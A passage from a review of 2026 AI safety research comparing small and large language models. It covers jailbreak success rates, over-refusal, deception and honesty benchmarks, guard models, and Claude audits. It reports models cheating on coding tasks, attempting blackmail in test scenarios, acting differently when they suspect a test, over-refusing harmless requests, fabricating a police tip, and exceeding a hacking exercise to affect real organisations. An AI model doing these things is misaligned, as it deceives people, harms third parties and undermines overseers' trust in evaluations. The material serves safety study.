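| Param2 (India) | 17 billion | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam (India) | 105 billion | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Measured only by attack success, CroissantLLM was far safer than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which complied with 52.9% of the same French prompts. But most of CroissantLLM's replies were irrelevant or made no sense. It scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, and the researchers excluded 100 of its 450 replies, mostly because the prompt was too long for the model. Param2 likewise looked safer than Sarvam on the Hindi prompts, although Sarvam refused about twenty times as often.

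Across the 27 local models, attack success had a correlation of −0.81 with the share of irrelevant or incoherent replies. Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety", another name for safety by incapacity. Some of the correlation is automatic, because a reply cannot fall into both categories. The raw shares are more persuasive evidence, since four of the seven local models with attack success below 35% gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

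Small models are more prone to this, but size is an unreliable sign of it, as Param2 shows. When Choi and colleagues grouped the local models by size, average attack success barely changed, at 60.5% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 64.6% for the middle group and 63.5% for those with more than 50 billion. Irrelevant and incoherent replies fell from about 22% in the first two groups to 12% in the largest. The remaining replies were refusals, which averaged about 18%, 13% and 24%, so the largest models refused most often.

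The leading models almost always gave relevant replies, so incapacity explains little of the difference in attack success between them. Average attack success was 92.0% for Llama 4 Maverick and 18.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, although both have about 400 billion parameters. The prompts were not equally hard for every model, because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked on one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Neither Llama nor Qwen was among those three, so this selection is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

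### Refusing too much

A model can also resist attacks by refusing anything that looks sensitive, including harmless requests. This over-refusal improves its score on a test made up only of harmful prompts, so Deniz and colleagues also asked harmless questions that sounded risky. Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more of these questions too (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models, which almost never gave unsafe answers, refused 16% to 21% of the harmless questions. The smallest Gemma 3 refused only 4%, so over-refusal does not explain its low unsafe rate.

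In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) examined whether model size predicts over-refusal. They gave models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Some questions were harmless, such as how important family is, and others touched on topics that safety training often targets, such as gay rights or religious tolerance. They measured how much more often each model refused the sensitive questions than the harmless ones. Among 17 models with safety training and a known parameter count, this gap had a rank correlation of only 0.169 with size (p = 0.517). If size had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about half the time.

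Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters more than size. The correlation only weakly supports this, because with so few models its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6. Their better evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family whose developers released a copy of each model after every stage of training. The same 32-billion-parameter model refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after fine-tuning on example answers, 18.6% after training on people's preferences and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

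The same model family shows that size can matter when the training method is the same. At the end of training, the gap between sensitive and harmless questions was 25.3 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 9.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model learned to refuse more from the same training stages, and it could have safely answered many of the questions it refused.

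## Training small models against single failures

Researchers can measure the effect of safety training more directly by training a small model against one failure, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, than by testing released models. Three teams published such experiments in 2026. All reported large gains, but only one also trained larger models the same way.

### How honest small models are to begin with

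*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 released models on several safety tests, three of which concern honesty. MASK pressures a model to state something false and checks whether the statement contradicts the model's answer to a neutral question. A model that only has its facts wrong would fail TruthfulQA but not MASK. DeceptionBench gives a model a reason to deceive and compares its written reasoning with its final answer. BeHonest tests a wider range of behavior, including whether a model admits what it does not know and answers consistently.

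The table gives average scores for the nine open models, where higher means more honest.

| Test | Four models with up to 30 billion parameters | Five larger models |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DeceptionBench | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| BeHonest | 0.56 | 0.66 |

A few models account for much of the gap. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.64 on MASK, and without it the larger models' average falls to 0.43. On DeceptionBench, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 0.97, while the other three large models averaged 0.69, barely above the small ones. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are far larger than the rest, but they also write out long reasoning before they answer, so their size may not explain their higher scores. The gap on BeHonest is more consistent, since only one small model outscored any of the larger ones.

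Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap among closed models. "Flash" versions, which companies sell as faster and cheaper, averaged 0.38 on MASK, compared with 0.57 for the others. But the Flash models came from Google and ByteDance and the others from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of company. A small model can also outscore larger ones from the same company, as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did on some safety tests.

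These scores describe small models as their developers released them, and better training might close the gap.

### AI agents as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better ways to train models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each run tried to fix one failure in one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

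| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
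| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of meeting the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

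The researchers matched each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve, so a typical small model might gain less.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next. They were not allowed to train on test questions or on answers from a stronger model, so distillation cannot explain the gains.

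For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The researchers combined the test results for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method leaves even one test unimproved.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, but the amount varied widely. Anthropic reports that their best methods closed 85% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. It reports 20% for human researchers' ideas on deception, but this comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

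Fixed tests may also overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues audited the trained models with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent scenarios and converse with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, even though the training had done very well on fixed tests.

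### What the agents' methods did

Most of the methods trained a model on its own answers. One of the methods for deception addressed a model that can name Australia's capital but repeats the wrong city when a document in the prompt does so. Gemma first answered plain questions, then was trained to give the same answers when the prompt applied pressure or contained a false statement. This could teach a model to ignore all added text, so the training set also included true statements in the same wording and harmless formatting instructions that the model had to follow. The set contained at most about 2,600 examples.

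The best method for reducing sycophancy used an altered copy of the small model as the teacher. It pushed the copy's internal activations away from a pattern associated with sycophantic answers, then trained the original model to match the copy's next-word probabilities. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. When they could also use probability matching, they closed up to 19%. The training method mattered more than the data here, whereas *How Far Can Camels Go?* suggested the opposite. However, this result comes from one failure in one model, with a single run for each condition.

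Anthropic's description of the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities" is too generous. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. The fix for reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 10 points. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability, but their tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 points.

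### Unseen tests and larger models

For every failure, the agents' top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. For deception, this test was DeceptionBench, which has the same name as the benchmark in *DeepSight* but was made by different researchers.

Training against several tests at once seems to have been essential. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection test, they closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second test, and results on a third got worse. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak test produced almost no average change on the others. Some of their rejected methods just made the model refuse more. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, although the researchers required at least 58%.

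The unseen tests still measured the same failure. Nobody checked, for example, whether a model trained not to be sycophantic in these runs had become worse at protecting privacy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fix could have caused a different failure without affecting the score.

They repeated the training on larger models, with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. The gains held up on the unseen tests, and the Petri ratings were no worse than before training. This is the closest any of the 2026 experiments comes to a matched comparison. The result weakens the case for preferring small models, because a developer who finds a fix on a small model can apply it to a larger one too. However, results from models less than five times larger are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

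In a separate experiment, the agents spent a week training two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, against ten failures at once. The average Petri rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for GLM and from 6.5 to 4.3 for Qwen. The models came from different families and received different training, so size may not explain Qwen's larger drop. Most individual attempts on Qwen improved all ten behaviours, which suggests that fixing one need not make another worse.

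Refusals of harmless requests limited these gains. The researchers rejected the agents' highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model because it refused too many such requests, even though it scored more than twice as well as the best version they accepted. The same problem contributed to 84 of the 90 rejections for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The approach also worked on a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Developers of large models can therefore also use targeted training with small datasets.

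### Reasoning only about suspicious prompts

A model that has learned only to refuse may miss a disguised harmful request. Reasoning about the request first can help, but a small model on a phone becomes slow if it reasons about everything. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason about safety only when a prompt looks like an attack.

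The training has two stages. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter teacher model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each of 10,000 harmful prompts, which were each accompanied by a written safety policy. A guard model, which only labels text as safe or unsafe, removed any harmful answers. In the second, the small models trained on the prompts, reasoning and answers without the policies, so that they would learn to reason without being given one.

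In the second stage, the researchers tried 10,000 disguised harmful prompts on each original small model to find which ones fooled it. They paired 1,500 of those with the teacher's reasoning, then mixed in 1,750 ordinary requests and 1,000 openly harmful ones, paired with immediate answers or refusals. This taught the model to reason about the kinds of prompts that had fooled it and to respond immediately to everything else.

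The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | Trained to refuse | Trained to reason every time | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

Shi and colleagues report that EASE has up to 17% lower attack success than refusal training and up to 90% less overhead than a model that reasons every time. The 17% is a difference in percentage points. It matches the Llama model's result on harmful requests from real conversations, where attack success fell from 26.1% to 8.4%, a cut of about two thirds. On harmless common-sense questions, the smallest model's average response shrank from 317 tokens to 31. On WildJailbreak, where most prompts call for reasoning, the saving was 32% to 48%.

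The safety came mainly from the first stage, which alone cut attack success against the smallest model to 6.5%. But after that stage the model reasoned about every prompt, and the speed came mainly from the second stage.

The students learned more from the 14-billion-parameter model than from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because R1's reasoning was too complex for them. A 7-billion-parameter teacher also worked less well than the 14-billion-parameter one. Its reasoning about safety was poorer, and removing its harmful answers from the training data did not make up for that.

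The protection carried over to other attacks. Three published jailbreak methods succeeded 12% to 44% of the time against the original models, but no more than 6% of the time against the EASE models. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, because the guard model that filtered EASE's training data also judged the results. The researchers also chose the teacher using 250 prompts from the WildJailbreak test set. They did not give a larger model the same training or test other failures, such as deception. The EASE models kept most of their general ability in tests, but the researchers did not check whether the models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

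### Training without human labels

EASE relied on an existing collection of harmful prompts. In *Self-MOA*, a method from Samsung researchers, the small model helps to generate its own prompts. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used this method to train four models with 1 billion to 2 billion parameters without new human labels.

Each round starts with copies of the small model rewriting harmful prompts to hide their purpose. The model answers each prompt several times, and two larger models, with 8 billion and 13 billion parameters, score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The small model then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with safety weighted at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01. Prompts that drew harmful answers are used to create the next attacks. The method uses no human labels, but it depends on the larger models' scores.

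On prompts meant to draw harmful answers, the trained models scored 41% better on safety than before training. They also scored 17% better than models trained on about 70,000 human-labeled examples, while using a sixth to an eleventh as much data. Human raters found a smaller advantage of 8%. Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell by 4%.

The 41% figure does not show that Self-MOA made the models safer than the versions their developers released, because the researchers had first removed the models' existing safety training. They fine-tuned the models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers so that any later improvement would come from Self-MOA. Saha and colleagues say that results may differ for models that already have safety training.

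Removing the safeguards changed scores on general ability tests by only about 1% on average. Anyone who downloads a small model could remove its safeguards in the same way. The researchers did not test this on the finished Self-MOA models, so it is unclear whether the new safety training would be any harder to remove than the old.

The improvement carried over to SALAD-Bench, a separate collection of more than 21,000 harmful questions, where the models scored 35% better than at the start. SALAD-Bench still tests for the same broad failure, answering harmful requests. The researchers did not train any larger models because they lacked the resources, and they warn that larger models might generate stronger attacks.

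### Size and evidence in medical answers

In medicine, a model can cause harm by answering an innocent question wrongly, so knowledge matters as well as willingness to refuse. *Truth, Trust, and Trouble* (2025) compared models on 210 safety-sensitive health questions. A 7-billion-parameter model with medical training scored 0.90 for harmlessness, a general model of the same size scored 0.81, and a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.92. The paper concludes that specialised training matters more than size, but these scores can't establish that because the larger model also had medical training.

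In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the information in the prompt but not the models' training. They gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A radiologist had identified which wrong answers could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The table gives averages across all 34 models.

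| Information supplied with the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Passages from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the site | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could read | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| A clinician's notes | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same notes plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

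All 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors with the clinician's notes. But the clinician wrote those notes knowing the correct answer, so these results show the most that good evidence could achieve. Retrieval, which a hospital could actually use, helped much less. The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the simple one but also slightly more high-risk errors, so accuracy was an imperfect guide to safety.

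Wind and colleagues calculated that the information supplied explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family only 8%. The 8% doesn't measure the effect of size, because a family such as Qwen contains both small and large models, and differences between them fall mostly into the 43% of variation that neither factor explains. The study's evidence on size is more indirect. Within a family, high-risk error rates typically varied by 3.8 percentage points without outside information and by only 1.0 with the clinician's notes, so good evidence made the choice of model matter less.

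One part of the study did compare smaller models with larger ones, in groups of three that voted on each answer. Without outside information, three models with 24 billion to 32 billion parameters made high-risk errors on 4.5% of questions, compared with 7.5% for three models with at least 70 billion. With passages from the radiology website, the rates were 5.5% and 5.0%. The test had 200 questions, so the gaps were six questions and one question.

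## Claude Haiku 4.5: a small model that outscored its larger siblings

In October 2025, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the model had a "statistically significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviors" on a broad safety test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.1. It called Haiku 4.5 "by this metric, our safest model yet". At the time, Anthropic sold its Claude models in three tiers: Haiku was small and cheap, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was large and expensive.

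Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so "small" is an inference from the product line. The company says Haiku 4.5 is smaller than the other two and codes about as well as the earlier Sonnet 4, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Outsiders can't tell from this whether it has half as many parameters as Sonnet 4.5 or a twentieth.

### How the automated audit works

Anthropic counts behaviour as misaligned if a model helps people do harm or takes undesirable actions on its own initiative. The company measured this with an automated audit. Chen and colleagues checked their retrained models with Petri, a modified version of that audit.

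Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes a procedure in which an auditor model, here Sonnet 4.5, tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. The auditor can write the developer's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Sonnet 4.5 then graded 830 of the transcripts on 18 criteria, scoring each scenario from 0 to 100%.

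The headline result comes from a catch-all criterion called "misaligned behavior". Other criteria cover particular failures, such as cooperating with terrorists, flattering or deceiving the user, resisting shutdown and taking drastic action unasked. A few measure behavior that isn't a failure in itself, such as how often the model suspects it is being tested.

Each published score is an average over all the scenarios, including those where the behaviour had little chance of arising. For example, a conversation about a user's delusions gives a model no opportunity to help steal another model, but it still lowers the average for that criterion. A model may therefore have a low score despite behaving very badly in a few scenarios. Anthropic treats only the differences between models as informative.

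Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models compared. It rated Haiku 4.5 slightly better than itself, so its ratings didn't simply favour its own answers. But two models from the same company may share faults that neither would detect in the other.

### A slight lead and a model that suspected a test

Anthropic was more cautious in the system card than in the announcement. In the card, it wrote that Haiku 4.5 had scored "slightly better" than Sonnet 4.5, with no large difference on any single criterion. It thought a small improvement was likely, but said it was not confident in such fine comparisons.

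The two documents are consistent. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can still come from a flaw in the test, and Anthropic had found one. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9% of the transcripts (about 75), somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and more than three times as often as Opus 4.1. Anthropic had already added a filter to make the scenarios more realistic. In an earlier version without the filter, Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion more than seven times as often as Opus 4.1.

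A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose Haiku 4.5 scored zero for misalignment in those 75 transcripts only because it was suspicious, and would otherwise have averaged 50%. Its overall score would then be 4.5 percentage points too low. The same correction would raise Sonnet 4.5's score by nearly as much, so the order of those two might not change, but it would raise Opus 4.1's by less than 1.5 points. This flaw could therefore distort the comparison with Opus, the larger and older model, the most.

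The 9% includes only suspicion that the model stated. Anthropic assumed that the model also had unstated suspicions in a separate set of tests, which tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of such scenarios. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust the results enough to report them in full.

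A good score on a well-known test can also come from training aimed at that test. In later experiments, Anthropic trained models on material close to the blackmail scenarios. The models misbehaved less in those scenarios, but they did not improve in audits that the training had not targeted. Training on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles Claude should follow, improved behaviour more widely. Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5's safety training only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of either kind of training it received.

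Anthropic also examined Haiku 4.5 less closely than Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for signs of hidden misalignment, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Anthropic did not study Haiku 4.5's internals or arrange government testing before its release, because the model did not advance the frontier of capability. The claim that Haiku 4.5 was the safest model yet therefore rested on less evidence than the claims about Sonnet 4.5.

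### Size or a newer generation?

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the closest match here because they came out two weeks apart, but Anthropic has not said whether they received the same safety training. The system card also includes results for Opus 4.1 and for Haiku 3.5, the previous small model, which help separate the effect of size from the effect of model generation.

| Test | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
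|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 60% | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | 33% | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks when told not to | 5% | 23% | 20% | 45% |

Haiku 3.5 did best on harmful requests partly because it refused so much. It wouldn't tell parents the warning signs of radicalisation, for instance. Haiku 4.5 almost never refused harmless requests, so over-refusal can't explain its good results. It occasionally answered questions about biological weapons with general information, where Haiku 3.5 had refused. Anthropic judged the information far too vague to help an attacker.

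On coding tasks that invite cheating, Haiku 4.5 differs far more from the older Haiku than from either larger model. This suggests that a model's generation matters more than its tier, although Haiku 4.5 was also much more capable than the older Haiku and may have had less need to cheat. Whether Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 does better depends on the test.

Which model is safer can also depend on software outside the model. When Anthropic hid malicious instructions in files and websites that the models used while operating a computer, Haiku 4.5 resisted 72.2% of the attacks and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 78.0%. With added classifiers to detect attacks, Haiku 4.5 resisted 92.4% and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 82.6%.

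### Why Haiku 4.5 got a lighter safety standard

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a less strict security and deployment standard than the ASL-3 it applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. ASL-3 makes a model's parameters harder to steal and adds measures against using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, a model's safety standard depends on what it can do, so Haiku 4.5's good audit score was not the reason for its standard. For biology, the main concern was whether Haiku 4.5 could substantially help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a biological weapon. For autonomy, Anthropic tested whether it could reliably complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

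The company ran these tests on several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to assist without the usual refusals. It reported results from the version that scored highest on most tests. This comes much closer to measuring worst-case capability than the audit did, because refusals would not be mistaken for inability. The main comparison was with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

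| Capability test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software problems solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on the first virology task, though Opus 4.1 scored higher than both, at 0.85. Anthropic inferred from Haiku 4.5's poor result on the second task that the model could not reliably design genetic sequences. Haiku 4.5 scored below the policy's 50% threshold on software. The policy set no threshold for hacking. Anthropic concluded from the results as a whole that the model did not need ASL-3.

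Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, Anthropic relied on automated tests to check it for dangerous capabilities. Experts did not try to get dangerous help from it, and Anthropic ran no trials of whether people did better with its assistance. If a later Haiku matched Opus 4.1 in virology, a perfect audit score would not justify keeping it under ASL-2.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting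 forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police heard about it on October 7. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

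Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the model from using the form. The model made up a witness statement to complete a task it had set itself.

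The incident proves that a model with an excellent audit score can do this outside a simulation, but not that Haiku 4.5 does so more often than Sonnet 4.5 or than its audit score implied. Estimating a rate requires knowing how many similar tasks the model carried out, and even then a single event gives only a rough estimate. If there had been 1,000 such tasks, the best estimate would be one false report per 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Comparing models would also require giving the larger ones the same tasks.

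The number of known incidents also depends on what a company looks for. Less than three weeks before it found the tip, Anthropic had published the results of a search of about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and no others as severe. A search for signs of hacking could easily miss an ordinary web form.

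The number of runs is known for an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This rate applies only to conditions like those of the exercise, so comparing it with Haiku 4.5's audit score or its one false tip can't show that the larger model is less safe.

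### Small and large Claude models in 2026

Later releases did not consistently favour the smaller model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that the model showed fewer undesirable behaviours than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But in the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 5 fell short of recent models in the Opus class and the more capable Mythos class. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model on the automated audit, surpassing both the cheaper Sonnet 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.

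A newer model isn't always safer either. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that, without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others, and that trade-off may explain part of the change.

Haiku 4.5 did worse than larger models on one later test. Anthropic checked whether its models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports measurable favouritism in Haiku 4.5, less in Sonnet 4.6 and almost none in Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The larger models showed less favouritism, but Haiku 4.5 was also the oldest of the four.

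Audit scores from different years are hard to compare because the test keeps changing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same outside summary, reports that by the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was running 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios. Models' awareness of being tested also remains a problem, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

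A lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. *Section 4a*, another part of the summary, quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Expected harm is the rate of bad actions multiplied by the average harm each one does. If a large model misbehaves half as often as a small one but does ten times as much damage each time, its expected harm is five times as high. The audit can help estimate the rate, but it provides little information about the damage.

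Small models are also becoming more capable, so their mistakes may do more harm. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it scored 1,620 points on a test of professional work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it resists prompt injection much better than Haiku 4.5 and is also better at finding software vulnerabilities.

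## Small guard models that check other models

Guard models, which only label text as safe or unsafe, are a better test of targeted training than chatbots because a lack of ability can't make them seem safe. A guard that can't decode a disguised harmful question lets it through, which counts as a failure.

### Misses and false alarms

A company can use a guard model to check each prompt sent to its main model, each answer the main model produces, or both. The guard reads the text along with a list of hazards, such as weapons or self-harm, and returns a verdict. Most guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), and need a graphics processor to run quickly.

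A guard model can miss harmful text or block a harmless request. How much a miss matters depends on the main model, which may refuse anyway or know too little to help. Wrongly blocking one request does little harm, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and a guard wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 harmless requests and at most 10 harmful ones, so at least nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes.

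Developers can adjust how suspicious a text must look before the guard blocks it. With a higher threshold, the guard blocks fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which balance the developers chose.

### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. In two families, the smaller version was more accurate than the larger one. The table shows those four models and the most accurate guard overall.

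| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% |

Harmful prompts made up 65% of the test, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 65%. Seven of the ten guards scored lower, including both of the small winners.

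The small Llama Guard was more accurate than the larger version largely because it flagged more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the rates in the table, if 10 in 10,000 requests were harmful, it would catch about six of them and misjudge some 3,600 harmless ones. The larger version would catch two and misjudge about 270. Some of the small model's errors may be replies that Young's software could not read as a verdict and counted as wrong. Few companies would choose the smaller model on these figures.

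ShieldGemma 2B is a better example of a small guard outperforming a larger one, since it caught many more harmful prompts than the 9-billion-parameter version with almost no extra false alarms. But its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on how Young worded its instructions, and that 20-point range is much wider than the eight-point gap between the two sizes. ShieldGemma's balance between missed harmful content and false alarms also changes from test to test. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models caught unsafe content well but often flagged safe content too.

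Two of the ten guards, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and one of IBM's Granite guards, also failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. They did this in more than a tenth of their replies, and sometimes wrote the harmful material themselves. Young suspects that this comes from building guards from general-purpose chat models.

### The fall on new prompts

Most of the prompts came from published collections, which guard developers may have used for training. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, often presenting a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and its rank among the nine guards with reported results fell from first to fifth.

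The two sets contained different mixes of prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the published ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would do worse on the new set even if its judgement were no worse. This difference explains nearly all of the 26-point fall for Llama Guard 3 8B. The study's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful published prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard, however, did detect harmful prompts less reliably in the new set, catching only 29% to 36% of them, compared with about 90% in the published set.

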